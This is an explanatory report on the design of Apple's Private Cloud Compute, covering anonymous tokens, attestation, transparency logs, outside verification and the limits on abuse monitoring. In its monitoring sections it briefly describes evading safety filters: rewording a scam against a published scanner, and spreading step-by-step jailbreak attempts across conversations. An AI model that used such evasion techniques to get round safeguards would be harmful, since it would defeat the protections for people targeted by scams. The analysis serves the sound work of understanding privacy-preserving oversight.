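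When the Mac spends the token, Apple receives 5 and 14, but its records from the signing show only 7 and 28. If Apple looked for a random number that turns 5 into 7, it would find 2. But another device with the token 4 and the random number 10 would also have sent 7, because 4 × 10³ = 4,000 leaves a remainder of 7. For practically any spent token and any entry in the signing records, some random number connects the two. The records therefore fit every user equally well, so more computing power wouldn't help Apple identify the user.

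The argument assumes that Apple signs everyone's tokens with the same key. If it used a separate key for each person, it could tell whose token it was from the key that verifies it. Zhou and colleagues found that TGTs, even from different devices, differed only in the nonce, a number meant to be unique to each token. We would expect this if the devices shared a key.

Blind signatures also don't hide timing. If only one device fetched a token in a given minute and a token was used a moment later, Apple could guess that the same device did both. The Mac's stock of tokens makes such guesses harder, because the Mac may fetch a token hours before using it.

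Apple uses blind signatures for both kinds of token but departs from the standard in how it makes the One-Time Token's nonce. Dittmar and colleagues found that this nonce is a cryptographic fingerprint of the TGT combined with a number called a salt. Anyone who has the TGT, the salt and the One-Time Token can therefore confirm that they belong together. The researchers class this as a vulnerability but note that only the node answering the request receives all three.

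The salt probably matters less than that label suggests. The node receives the TGT anyway, so it could recognise two requests from the same device without the salt. Outside the node, the salt protects the user as long as nobody can guess it. The Token Granting Service handles the TGT and another server handles the One-Time Token, but Apple can't match the two without the salt.

### From the Mac to the node and back

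With its tokens ready, the Mac can send the doctor's letter:

1. *Finding nodes.* The Mac asks a load balancer, a machine that spreads work across the data centre, for nodes. The load balancer returns a small set that are likely to be free. Because this exchange also goes through the relay, the load balancer doesn't receive the Mac's network address.
2. *Checking the nodes.* The Mac examines the attestation from each node. A certificate must show that the node's keys belong to hardware that Apple has vetted, and the fingerprints of its software must match a release in the public transparency log. The Mac rejects any node that fails.
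3. *Encrypting the request.* The request contains the letter, the instruction to summarise it, the choice of model and some settings. The Mac encrypts all of this with one key and then encrypts that key separately for each node it has accepted. This is like locking a document in a box and giving a copy of the key to each of a few people. The TGT goes inside the box.
4. *Sending it.* The Mac attaches a One-Time Token and the little information needed to find the right model. It wraps everything in a further layer of encryption and sends the package to the relay. Cloudflare and Fastly are among the companies that run relays for Apple. The relay forwards the package without the Mac's network address.
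5. *Checking the payment.* Apple's PCC gateway removes the outer layer, checks the One-Time Token and passes the request, still encrypted, to a node.
6. *Answering.* The node decrypts the request and checks the TGT. It then runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the letter.

Newer features may involve several nodes. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published documents, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that Apple expanded the contents page of its PCC Security Guide, a technical manual for researchers, on 7 July 2026. The contents list copied by ConductAtlas includes "transitive trust", in which one node checks the attestations of other nodes on behalf of the user's device, and an agent that coordinates tools across nodes. For such requests, the device doesn't check every node itself, so it relies on the nodes it has checked to reject any that shouldn't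 take part.

In tests, PCC's token checks were looser than Apple's documents suggest. Dittmar and colleagues used the same One-Time Token two to five times and sent successful requests with tokens from another Mac. Nodes also accepted a TGT after the researchers overwrote its signature with zeros. Zhou and colleagues found the likely reason in Apple's published code. The node checks the signature, but by default it lets the request continue if the check fails.

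These gaps could let someone use more of the service than Apple intended, but they don't expose anyone's text. Apple protects the text by encrypting requests to the nodes, not by using tokens.

### Who can see what

Each party handles a different part of the information:

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service (Apple) | The network address, the device and whether the user may use PCC | The finished TGT; any request |
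| Relay (outside companies) | The network address; the size and timing of encrypted traffic | Tokens, prompts and answers |
| Token Granting Service (Apple) | The TGT and how many One-Time Tokens the device obtains with it | The user's identity and network address; finished One-Time Tokens; any request |
| Load balancer (Apple) | Which model the request needs and which nodes are free | The user's identity and network address; the prompt |
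| Gateway (Apple) | The One-Time Token, routing details and approximate size of the request | The user's identity and network address; the TGT; the prompt |
| Node | The prompt, the answer and both tokens | The user's name and network address, unless the prompt contains them |
| Apple staff | Records from Apple's services outside the nodes, and approved logs and metrics from the nodes | Prompts and answers |

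The relay protects the user's identity only if its operator and Apple don't share records. If they did, Apple could match a network address to a One-Time Token and find out roughly when the woman used PCC and for what type of task. It still couldn't read the letter, because neither company has a node's key.

The letter probably contains the woman's name and her doctor's, so the data on the node may identify her despite the relay and the tokens. Her privacy therefore also depends on what can leave the node.

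### What keeps the text inside the node

Apple set five requirements for PCC. The first four govern how PCC handles a request, and the fifth, verifiable transparency, lets outside researchers check Apple's claims.

*Stateless computation on personal user data* means that PCC may use the data it receives "exclusively for the purpose of fulfilling the user's request". Neither Apple's staff nor anyone else except the user may access the data, even while the node is processing it. After returning the response, PCC must not keep any of the data, including in logs or for debugging.

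The node deletes the data when it finishes a request. It also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data, in case something remains there by accident. Each time the node restarts, the Secure Enclave, a security component in Apple's chips, creates new random encryption keys for the disk volume that holds data. It doesn't keep the old keys, so data written before the restart becomes unreadable.

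Protection is stronger at restart because the hardware enforces it. Between restarts, the user depends on software to delete what it should. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete a request it has decrypted.

PCC has also become less strictly "stateless". The July contents list describes a "Multi-Turn Agent" for conversations, which works over a persistent connection "with bounded cross-request state". If the woman asks a follow-up question about her letter, PCC may therefore still hold something from her earlier request. Apple promised in 2024 that no user data would remain in any form after the response, which is consistent with this design only if the whole conversation counts as one request.

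*Enforceable guarantees* means that Apple must be able to constrain and analyse every component critical to PCC's privacy and security. The guarantees can't depend on outside components such as load balancers. Apple must also collect performance figures and error logs in ways that don't undermine privacy.

Encrypting requests to the nodes means that users don't have to trust the load balancer or the gateway with their text. Each node can run only programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can change it while the node is running. The Secure Enclave also prevents anyone from copying the keys that decrypt requests.

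If an engineer changed a program to save every prompt, the program's fingerprint would change too, and devices would not send it data unless Apple had published that version in the transparency log.

Apple signs the software, which stops an employee or an intruder from changing a node on their own. But Apple itself could still publish a version that handled data differently, though outsiders would have a chance to discover the change.

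*No privileged runtime access* means that PCC must not contain privileged interfaces that would let the engineers who run the service bypass its privacy guarantees, even while fixing a serious outage. There must also be no way to widen anyone's access while a node is running, for example by loading more software.

Apple left out the usual tools for such access. Nodes have no remote shell, which administrators use to type commands on a distant machine, and no interactive debugger or general-purpose logging system. The only logs and metrics that can leave a node are those Apple has specified in advance and audited.

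If the doctor's letter caused an error, an engineer might see the error count rise but couldn't open the letter to find out why. A badly chosen metric could still reveal something about users' requests, and Apple says that several independent layers of review guard against this.

*Non-targetability* means that an attacker shouldn't be able to try to get particular users' data without trying to compromise the entire PCC system. Apple wants this to hold even against very skilled attackers who tamper with nodes before delivery or gain access to its data centres.

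Part of the defence is physical. Apple takes high-resolution images of a node's components during manufacturing, then seals the node and activates a tamper switch. Several teams inspect the node again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. The node receives the certificate that devices look for only after this inspection.

Apple calls the other part target diffusion. The information sent with a request doesn't identify the user, so the load balancer can't pick out one person's requests and send them to a compromised node. Each device also encrypts its request for only a few nodes, which limits how many requests any one node can decrypt.

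As an example with invented numbers, suppose PCC has 1,000 nodes, each device encrypts its request so that only 10 randomly chosen nodes can decrypt it, and an attacker controls one node. That node could decrypt 1% of requests. The attacker would need to control about 67 nodes to have a 50% chance of decrypting a particular request, and an attack that wide is more likely to be noticed.

Even with target diffusion, a regular user could well be exposed at some point. If the woman sent 100 requests, there would be a 63% chance that the single compromised node could decrypt at least one. The attacker couldn't choose her in advance, but could still recognise her if a decrypted request contained her name.

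Target diffusion also limits what Apple can do about a suspect. If the police asked Apple to examine requests from one Mac, it couldn't divert those requests to a special node, because the load balancer can't identify which requests came from that Mac.

### PCC on Google's servers

Apple originally ran PCC only in its own data centres, on chips it designed. In June 2026 it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would go to servers in Google's data centres. Apple had built its new models using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. It sends the most demanding tasks to Google Cloud, including complex reasoning and "agentic" tasks, in which the model uses other software.

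This makes Apple's promise harder to keep, because another company owns the building and the machines, and neither Apple nor Google makes the main processors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how the system combines technology from three companies. Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the computer it runs on. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing protects data while its Blackwell graphics processors run the model. Google's Titan chip helps ensure the machine starts with the right software.

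Together, the Intel and NVIDIA technologies form a trusted execution environment. Attackers can sometimes get around such isolation, for example through side channels, indirect clues such as how long a computation takes. Apple therefore also applies its rules on transparency and privileged access to all the software on the machine, from the firmware to the applications, including the layer beneath the protected virtual machine. Google and Apple built that layer together as open-source software. Researchers have more code to inspect as a result, but Google can't keep the layer secret the way cloud companies often do.

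Apple also requires two independent *roots of trust* for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over. A root of trust is the hardware where attestation starts, and the device has to trust it without verifying it. With two from different vendors, an attacker would have to compromise both to make a machine with altered software look genuine.

Attestation alone doesn't protect against an attacker who buys a server with genuine Intel and NVIDIA processors and physically tampers with it in private. Apple guards against attacks on its hardware supply with a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine that belongs to PCC. A server missing from the ledger isn't part of the fleet, even if its chips are genuine.

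| | PCC on Apple silicon | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Apple's | Google's |
| Main processors | Apple silicon | Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors |
| Protection of decryption keys | Secure Enclave | A separate protected virtual machine, isolated from outside input |
| Safeguards against hardware tampering | Imaging, repeated inspections and a tamper switch | Ledger of machines and two roots of trust for sensitive components |
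| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |

Apple's devices trust only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google can't substitute its own version. If the design works, Google can see that its servers are busy and that encrypted traffic is arriving, but it can't read the requests. Since Apple can't read them either, neither company can check them for misuse.

Not all the protections were in place when Apple announced the expansion. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple would add them gradually during beta testing. In its announcement, Apple described a move towards "the complete set of protections throughout the summer preview period" but didn't identify the missing ones. People who tried the new features over the summer may therefore have sent personal data to servers that did not yet meet Apple's full standard.

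In July, Apple added a pop-up that asks for the user's consent before a feature sends data to Google Cloud (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). It appears in both iOS 26 and iOS 27, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026). Users now have some notice that their data may go to Google's data centres, whereas Dittmar and colleagues had found that devices did not notify users when they switched from a local model to PCC.

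After the summer preview, Siri AI began to reach users in September as an English-language beta, and Apple added five languages in October. By November, Apple's most capable cloud model was running on NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud under PCC's protections, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Observer attributes to Apple the claim that the company can't access the data.

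Apple promised to explain the Google Cloud system in more detail in a Security Guide update later in 2026. The guide's July contents list had no topic on Google Cloud. ConductAtlas detected another change on 14 August and rated it low in severity.

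## What can outsiders verify about Private Cloud Compute?

Most public knowledge of how Private Cloud Compute (PCC) works internally comes from Apple, which has an interest in making it sound safe. To address this concern, Apple promises "verifiable transparency", meaning that outsiders can check the server software themselves.

Outsiders might want to check three separate claims about PCC:

- The software that Apple publishes is the software that its servers run.
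- That software keeps no user data.
- The model behaves safely, for example by refusing to help with a scam.

A phone can check which software a Private Cloud Compute server runs. Someone has to study that software to learn whether it keeps data, and people have to test a model's answers to find out how it behaves.

### What Apple publishes

In 2024 Apple committed to recording every production release of PCC in a transparency log. The log contains cryptographic fingerprints of the software, called measurements. Each fingerprint is a number computed from the software, and it changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one character. Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging a release, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner.

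Apple publishes this software as *binaries*, the form a processor runs. They are complete but hard for people to read. It publishes *source code*, the form programmers write, only for some components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists several, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces those checks, and a filter that limits which logs can leave a node.

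Researchers can also run the software themselves in Apple's *Virtual Research Environment* (VRE), which starts a PCC release in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. They can use it to download releases, check the log for consistency, send prompts to demonstration models and modify the software to see what happens. Most of the programs run exactly as they do on a real node, but Apple adapted the startup process and the core of the operating system for the virtual machine.

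Apple pays outsiders who find serious flaws in PCC. The highest reward, $1 million, is for a remote attack that lets the attacker run their own code on a node with whatever permissions they choose. Apple also offers up to $250,000 for a remote attack that exposes a user's request data outside PCC's protected area, and up to $50,000 for finding data that Apple exposes by accident. None of the published categories covers harmful answers from the model, although Apple will consider any security issue with a significant impact on PCC.

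### How a device matches a server to the log

Suppose an Apple engineer secretly alters a node's software so that it saves every prompt. A Mac that checks the node's attestation finds no matching release in the log, so it doesn't encrypt its request for that node. The node can stay online, but it can't decrypt any request it receives.

The engineer can't simply have the altered program report the fingerprint of an approved release, because the node's security hardware certifies the measurements. Adding the code after attestation wouldn't work either, because nobody can change a node's list of approved programs while the node is running.

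Apple's remaining option is to log the altered version. Devices would then send data to it, but Apple would have left a permanent record and would be obliged to publish the binary.

The record is permanent because of how such logs work. They usually rely on a *Merkle tree*, one of the concepts behind Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to designing them. Suppose a log contains four releases with the fingerprints A, B, C and D:

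1. The log's operator combines A and B and computes a fingerprint of the pair, AB. It does the same with C and D to get CD.
2. The operator combines AB and CD and computes one last fingerprint, the *root*, which it signs. The root depends on every entry in the log.
3. To prove that release C is in the log, the operator provides only D and AB.
4. The device already has C from the node's attestation. It computes CD from C and D, then the root from AB and CD, and compares the result with the signed root.

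The proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with 1,024 releases, it needs only ten fingerprints, because each one halves the part of the log left to cover. If the operator later deleted or altered release B, the root would change, and anyone who had kept the old root could show that the log's history had been changed.

A dishonest operator could still show one log to a particular phone and a different one to researchers. To detect this, someone has to compare the roots each received. The VRE helps researchers check the public log, and Dittmar and colleagues note that users can use records on their own devices to review the status of the servers' software.

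Two gaps remain. Outsiders may have to wait up to 90 days for the binary of a new release, and until then the log shows them that the software has changed but not how. Apple also writes the software that performs the device's check, so an iOS or macOS update could weaken that check.

Dittmar and colleagues looked for problems in Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone and tested the live service from outside, but they had no access to the servers in Apple's data centres. They found that the devices use the PCC protocol, and they identified the program that validates attestations before a request leaves the device. The main departures they found concerned tokens.

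### Can anyone check the hardware?

A device can rely on an attestation only if the hardware that signed it is genuine. In June 2024, before Apple had released the code, the security firm Trail of Bits published *PCC*, a review that praised the design but warned that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. If Apple certified a machine it had built to produce false attestations, those attestations could name any release in the log, and inspecting the published binaries wouldn't expose the fraud.

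Most of the outside evidence on this point comes from auditors. Apple commissions the accounting firm EY to examine how it prepares and certifies nodes. Every quarter, Apple publishes the results for the previous 12 months in a SOC 3 report, a standard type of audit report on a company's internal controls. The reports for the years to 31 July 2025 (EY, 2025) and 30 April 2026 both concluded that Apple's controls were effective.

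The controls cover how a server becomes a PCC node. Apple must track the hardware over its lifetime, confirm that it is authentic and untampered, and check its software against the log. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part before Apple issues certificates, and each node must pass five checks. A rogue employee would therefore struggle to certify a fake node alone. The audits protect less against a decision by Apple's leadership, although an auditor might notice one.

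The audits leave out much of what a user might care about. EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. It doesn't examine users' devices, the accuracy of answers, or requests handled on the device or by ChatGPT. It also excludes physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which operate some of the data centres that PCC uses. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports each year.

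EY's reports list prompt deletion among Apple's commitments, but the controls they describe mostly concern how nodes are certified, so the reports are weak evidence that nodes delete prompts. EY intends the reports for Apple's management, business customers and members of an Apple research programme. Other people may read them but, under a notice at the front, may not rely on them.

Even a genuine node can leak data. Researchers have published attacks on trusted execution environments in which someone with physical access to a server tampers with its hardware. Some of these attacks expose data that the environment should protect. The most serious expose the keys that sign attestations, which could let a counterfeit server pass as a genuine one.

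Other weaknesses don't require physical access. Trail of Bits had discovered LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors that let an attacker who shared a processor with a victim read a language model's answers. It affected Apple's hardware but not NVIDIA's, and Apple's M2 chip was still vulnerable when Trail of Bits reviewed PCC. The firm thought PCC's design might reduce the risk, because an attacker can't easily arrange to share a node with a particular person.

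Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a node might extract data while the node is processing it. It relies on hardware inspections to make such attacks rare, and on target diffusion to stop attackers from steering a chosen person's requests to a node they control.

Outsiders can test part of target diffusion statistically, because Apple designed the load balancer so that people can audit its choice of nodes. Suppose an honest load balancer offers a device each node in 1% of requests. If one person's Mac received the same node in 60 of 200 requests instead of about two, someone would almost certainly be steering her requests. Trail of Bits objects that an attacker who controlled both a node and the load balancer should be able to fake the distribution, unless auditors measure it at the network level.

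These concerns are greater on Google Cloud, where PCC uses Intel's and NVIDIA's isolation technologies. Apple says it doesn't rely on them alone. Its ledger of machines and its two roots of trust for sensitive components should make it hard to pass off a counterfeit server as genuine, even with a key stolen from one vendor's hardware. PCC also regularly restarts the software that runs the model, which limits how long an intruder could exploit it.

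These measures help less if someone tampers with a machine that is already in the fleet, and outsiders can't inspect Google's data centres. The independent evidence also predates PCC's expansion to Google Cloud, which Apple announced in June 2026. Dittmar and colleagues finished their main tests in March, and EY's later report ends in April. Apple promised to publish all the binaries and to give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. Access to live nodes could reveal more than the VRE does, because a virtual machine on a Mac can't reproduce the physical hardware.

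### Does the software keep no data?

A match with the log shows which software a server is running. As *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out, attestation doesn't guarantee that the software is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors.

*Reproducible builds* would make the software easier to study. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical binary. Researchers could then read the source, compile it and compare the fingerprint of the result with the one in the log. If the fingerprints matched, they would know they had read the code that runs on the servers.

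Outsiders can't rebuild PCC's software from source to check that it matches the binaries. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple provides neither the full source code nor reproducible builds, and that the binaries lack symbols, the names programmers give to functions. A researcher can read the published source of the log filter and conclude that it works, but must examine the binary to find out whether the nodes use the same filter.

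The loose token checks the study found also contradicted Apple's documentation, which said PCC verifies that each One-Time Token came from the Token Granting Token sent with it. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. The mismatch gives outsiders a reason to distrust documentation as evidence of what the servers do, even when nobody meant to mislead them.

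Dittmar and colleagues also tested whether PCC's answers depended on earlier requests. They sent prompts without any previous conversation and repeated some of them between December 2025 and early March 2026. The answers stayed the same, as they should if a node starts afresh with each request.

The test could have caught Apple breaking its promise, because an answer that drew on an earlier prompt would have suggested that PCC had kept that prompt. But a node that saved every prompt to a hidden file and never used it would have passed. The test also predates Siri AI, whose conversations may require PCC to keep some information between requests.

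Outsiders have found at least one serious flaw in the node software. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the security company's researchers used the VRE to find a vulnerability that compromised PCC's privacy guarantees, and that he received $150,000 for it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the problem in a later release.

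Nodes with this flaw could have passed a device's attestation check, because they ran software Apple had published. The case also supports Apple's approach, since an outsider found the flaw using Apple's tools and Apple fixed it. On a conventional cloud service, he would probably have had no copy of the server software to examine.

The value of this openness depends on how many people use it. Dittmar and colleagues knew of no earlier in-depth research by outsiders on Apple Intelligence and PCC together. Some security researchers had used the VRE for other projects, such as running a virtual iPhone.

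### Does the model behave safely?

Attestation can use a fingerprint of a model's files to show whether anyone has changed them, but it can't show how the model will respond to a given request, such as one for a threatening letter. Apple's Virtual Research Environment (VRE) includes only demonstration models, so people who want to test the production model have to send prompts to the live service.

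Dittmar and colleagues tested the model's general knowledge and bias. When they gave it job applications that differed only in the candidates' names, it declined to choose, and when they forced it to, it always picked the first candidate, whatever the name. These results are mildly reassuring about one kind of discrimination, but the study didn't measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests. The researchers mention only that Apple applies filters similar to those of other AI models. Apple has since introduced new server models, so even the results on bias may be out of date.

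The developer interface Apple announced in June should make such tests easier. If testers sent 300 harmful prompts and the model refused them all, they could be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1% of prompts of the same kind. But an attacker could word a prompt in a way the testers hadn't tried, and Apple could replace the model after the test.

The evidence for the three claims is therefore uneven:

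| Claim | Strength of the outside evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The published software is what runs | Fairly strong on Apple's own servers; weaker on Google Cloud | Apple controls the hardware keys and the software that checks them |
| The software keeps no data | Moderate | Researchers have to analyse binaries, and may miss flaws |
| The model behaves safely | Weak | Neither attestation nor the audits test its answers |

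### Could Apple add monitoring without anyone noticing?

Suppose Apple decided to scan prompts for signs of fraud and send suspicious ones to its staff. Apple would have to log a release containing the new code, but it might be able to keep the monitoring secret until it published the binary, up to 90 days later.

Finding the monitoring code would still take a lot of work. A researcher would have to compare the new binary with the previous one and work out what each change does, without full source code or function names. Many of the changes would be routine fixes.

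Researchers can take a shortcut by concentrating on what leaves the node. Apple's staff could review a suspicious prompt only if it left the node in one of the permitted logs or metrics. Researchers can read the source code of the log filter, and a new entry that contained prompt text might stand out. A subtler signal, such as a number that indicates the type of misuse, would be harder to spot. Trail of Bits argued that a complete analysis would require Apple to disclose exactly which fields the logs can contain.

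Researchers would also need to know which parts of the code are active. The signature check that PCC skipped was present in the source code but had no effect on the live service. A release could similarly include monitoring code that stayed inactive until Apple enabled it.

The longer the monitoring code stayed in place, the more likely someone would be to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 5% chance of noticing the code in any one release. They would probably miss it if Apple removed it after a single release, but over 20 releases the chance that someone would notice it would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This assumes that researchers examine each release afresh, which may be optimistic when so few are known to have studied PCC.

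Apple would therefore take a considerable risk by secretly monitoring prompts for years. It could avoid that risk by announcing the change, but publishing the software would help people evade the monitoring. They could run the scanner on their own Macs and reword a scam until it got through.

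## Do Apple's privacy guarantees rule out abuse monitoring on the server?

Even if Apple announced that it was monitoring Private Cloud Compute (PCC), it would have to reconcile the monitoring with its privacy promises. A simple argument holds that it couldn't:

1. To monitor abuse, someone other than the user must learn what requests contain.
2. PCC lets nobody other than the user learn what requests contain.
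3. So nobody can monitor PCC for abuse.

Apple's promises strongly suggest that nobody but the user learns what requests contain. Apple pays bounties for flaws in PCC's privacy, and a feature that sent suspicious prompts to Apple staff would be such a flaw.

The claim that monitoring requires someone to learn the contents is easier to dispute, because software on the node has to process the text anyway and can refuse a request without telling anyone. Services outside the node can also count requests without decrypting them. The argument therefore rules out human reviewers but not all monitoring, and which other measures are possible depends on what each of Apple's requirements forbids.

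### Statelessness forbids histories

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) must not keep personal data after it returns a response. Like a zero-retention contract, this rule still allows PCC to block a request as it is processed, but prevents it from linking requests made on different days, because that would require keeping some record of the earlier ones.

Apple promised to retain no user data "in any form", so a node couldn't comply by keeping less than the full text. If it deleted each prompt but kept a score from 0 to 100 for how suspicious the prompt was, the score would still derive from the user's words. The user's device could store the score and send it with the next request, which would fit the promise better, but a misuser would then control the hardware holding the evidence against them.

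Apple's guarantees allow more monitoring within a single conversation, because the model needs the earlier messages again to make sense of a follow-up question. PCC's newer system for conversations also keeps limited information between requests. A check could therefore compare the tenth message with the nine before it and catch someone who leads the model step by step towards a forbidden answer. That person could avoid the check by spreading the steps over several conversations.

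### The ban on privileged access forbids human review

Apple's staff have no tool for reading a request on a node, even during a serious outage, so they cannot review requests as OpenAI's reviewers do.

Without reviewers, a filter's mistakes are harder to correct. If it blocks a novelist's murder scene, nobody at Apple can look at the scene and lift the block. Apple's promise doesn't stop users from sharing their own data, so the novelist could send Apple the scene with a complaint, but a scammer whose request got past the filter would have no reason to report it.

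Apple requires its guarantees to be "entirely technically enforceable", so it can't rely on a rule about when employees may read prompts. It therefore could not solve this by letting a few trusted employees read flagged prompts, as Anthropic does for its most capable models. Anthropic's approach keeps a way to read prompts and restricts its use.

### Non-targetability forbids tracing a request to an account

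Apple wrote this requirement with attackers in mind, but the same design prevents Apple from identifying people who misuse PCC. If the software on a node detected a death threat and reported the token that came with it, Apple still couldn't look up whose token it was, because of the blind signature.

Apple also can't single out suspicious requests before they reach a node. Its design prevents anyone from choosing a node "based on the user or their content", so the load balancer can't send likely scams to an inspection server. A node might still pass a request to another node for a safety check, because nodes can verify one another on behalf of the device. The text would stay inside PCC.

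But non-targetability doesn't stop Apple from refusing a token. Apple can exclude a token's holder without knowing who they are, much as a shop can cancel a gift card by its number.

### What the requirements leave alone

Apple's privacy guarantees barely limit its ability to patch. Apple keeps complete control over PCC's software, including on Google's servers, so it can replace a model or tighten a filter for everyone. It may not always need a new software release for this, since the contents list of Apple's Security Guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, mentions "runtime-configurable properties" that manage how nodes behave between restarts.

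Apple could also, in principle, learn from aggregate patterns, because some approved metrics can leave a node. A count of blocked requests would show a sudden rise in attempted misuse without revealing any prompt. But it wouldn't show what people had tried, which engineers would need to know to fix the filter.

Verifiable transparency, the last of the five requirements, would oblige Apple to publish the software containing a safety check, but it doesn't forbid the check.

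### Does a safety check help fulfil the request?

Even a check that keeps no records and tells nobody could conflict with Apple's requirement that PCC use personal data "exclusively" to fulfil the user's request. Apple also puts the promise more narrowly, saying that PCC uses the data "only to perform the operations requested by the user". Someone who asks for a scam letter has not asked PCC to decide whether the letter is a scam, so on a strict reading the check would break the promise by using that person's data to protect others.

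The strict reading is hard to accept because it would also rule out ordinary refusals. A model trained to refuse certain requests has to process each prompt to decide whether to refuse, and nobody would say that it uses the prompt for a separate purpose when it does refuse. A separate classifier that runs beside the model, affects only the current answer and then discards the prompt does much the same job.

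It makes more sense to judge a check by what happens to its result. If the result only determines the answer the user receives, the check is part of handling the request. If the result changes how PCC treats a later request, or leaves the node as a report about the user, PCC has used the data for something beyond the original request, even if no person ever sees it. A count of blocked requests is a less clear case because it identifies nobody, but Apple would still be using something it learned from users' prompts to improve its service.

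PCC may already have a component suited to such checks. The Security Guide's contents list includes a Private Filter Service that answers "probabilistic membership queries" from other PCC components without the queries leaving the protected part of the system. Membership queries check whether an item is on a list. Probabilistic systems save space by accepting occasional errors, typically false matches.

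Companies use lists like this to recognise dangerous web addresses, but also for routine tasks, such as checking whether a database contains an entry before searching it. The contents list doesn't give the purpose of Apple's service. It shows that PCC can privately compare data with a list, which is weak evidence that Apple looks for misuse that way.

There is better evidence that PCC refuses some requests. Dittmar and colleagues argue that their chat program for PCC created little potential for abuse because Apple's filters still applied. But they don't describe the filters, so the refusals could come from a separate classifier or from the model's training.

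### How Apple limits people it can't identify

The measures that researchers have observed most clearly count requests without examining them. The Token Granting Service can count how many One-Time Tokens a device obtains with its Token Granting Token (TGT). It can slow the supply, or stop it by blocklisting the TGT.

Besides the daily limit of about 1,000 requests per TGT, Dittmar and colleagues encountered a penalty that disabled a TGT for one to two months. They once triggered it with only 400 consecutive requests in a day. They suspect that Apple periodically scans for TGTs that request new batches unusually often.

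Zhou and colleagues estimated the daily limit at several million tokens per user, where a token is a piece of text rather than a credential. At 1,000 requests a day, three million tokens would come to 3,000 per request, or a few pages of text. The two teams may therefore have measured the same limit in different units.

The long suspension shows that a sanction based on volume can shut users out for a long time, but also that it can target the wrong people. The researchers were running standard tests of general knowledge, so they probably lost access because of how they used the service rather than what they asked. The Token Granting Service can mistake an academic running a large benchmark for an attacker, but it cannot tell a scammer who sends 20 requests a day from any other user.

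Such limits are most useful against misuse that requires many attempts. Someone trying hundreds of variations of one forbidden prompt could stay under 1,000 requests but still trigger the suspension. The limits would do less against a campaign spread over many users. In the distillation case, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, fewer than PCC allowed from a single TGT in a day. Such a campaign would be harder to run against PCC than against a service that accepts anyone with an email address, because PCC requires a genuine Apple device, and thousands of those would be expensive.

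Even so, determined users can send PCC many requests. In slides for a June 2026 conference, Dittmar and colleagues, a small academic team, report making more than 40,000 requests with more than 60 TGTs in about 20 hours of continuous testing, or roughly 2,000 requests an hour.

In June 2026, Apple disclosed more about its limits, telling app developers that it uses each user's iCloud account to count their PCC requests. It didn't say how many requests an ordinary user or an iCloud+ subscriber may send, and the researchers' figure of 1,000 may be out of date.

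Counting by account can be compatible with anonymous tokens. The Identity Service, which issues TGTs, can identify the account and could limit how many TGTs it receives. It could also pass the user's subscription level, but not their name, to the service that enforces the limit. Either method might let Apple find out how heavily someone uses PCC, but neither would reveal what they use it for.

### How Apple could sanction harmful content

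The device also puts the TGT inside the encrypted request, which only the node can read. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple states in its documentation that this would allow action against abuse in the future, but that it has not implemented such action.

Blocking a One-Time Token would do little, because it would affect only a request that the user had already made. The TGT stays the same for days, so blocking it would affect later requests too. Encrypting the TGT together with the prompt keeps the gateway from using it to link a person's requests.

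Apple hasn't said how a sanction would work. One version would need four steps:

1. A safety check on the node finds that a prompt asks for something seriously harmful.
2. The node sends the TGT, but not the prompt, to the Token Granting Service.
3. The Token Granting Service puts the TGT on its blocklist and stops exchanging it for One-Time Tokens.
4. The device can use the One-Time Tokens it has already stored until they expire.

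The blocklist already exists, so the missing part is a report from the node. Apple would learn from this report that the holder of a certain token had sent a harmful request. It wouldn't know who the person was or exactly what they had written, but it would know something about the contents. Reporting a request therefore goes further than only refusing it, and is hard to reconcile with a promise that the data is available to nobody but the user.

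Apple could avoid the conflict by giving nodes the blocklist and having them refuse any request that came with a blocked TGT, without sending a report. Apple would then need a reason other than a node's report to block the token, such as suspicious volume. The plan to use the TGT against abuse therefore doesn't prove that Apple intends to act on what people write.

False alarms would be a serious problem if nodes reported harmful requests. Suppose a check wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, and Apple blocked a TGT after a single flag. Someone who made 1,000 harmless requests in a year would have a 63% chance of losing access at least once, and no reviewer could read the request and reverse the decision. Apple could wait for several flags before blocking a TGT, but then it would have to record earlier ones. The nodes must be stateless, so another service would have to keep that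 record, and more information about people's requests would leave the nodes.

The blind signature also limits how long the penalty could last. When a device requests a new TGT, the Identity Service can't check whether Apple blocked the old one, because it never received the finished token. It can limit how many replacements it issues, but it can't refuse one for past misuse of PCC.

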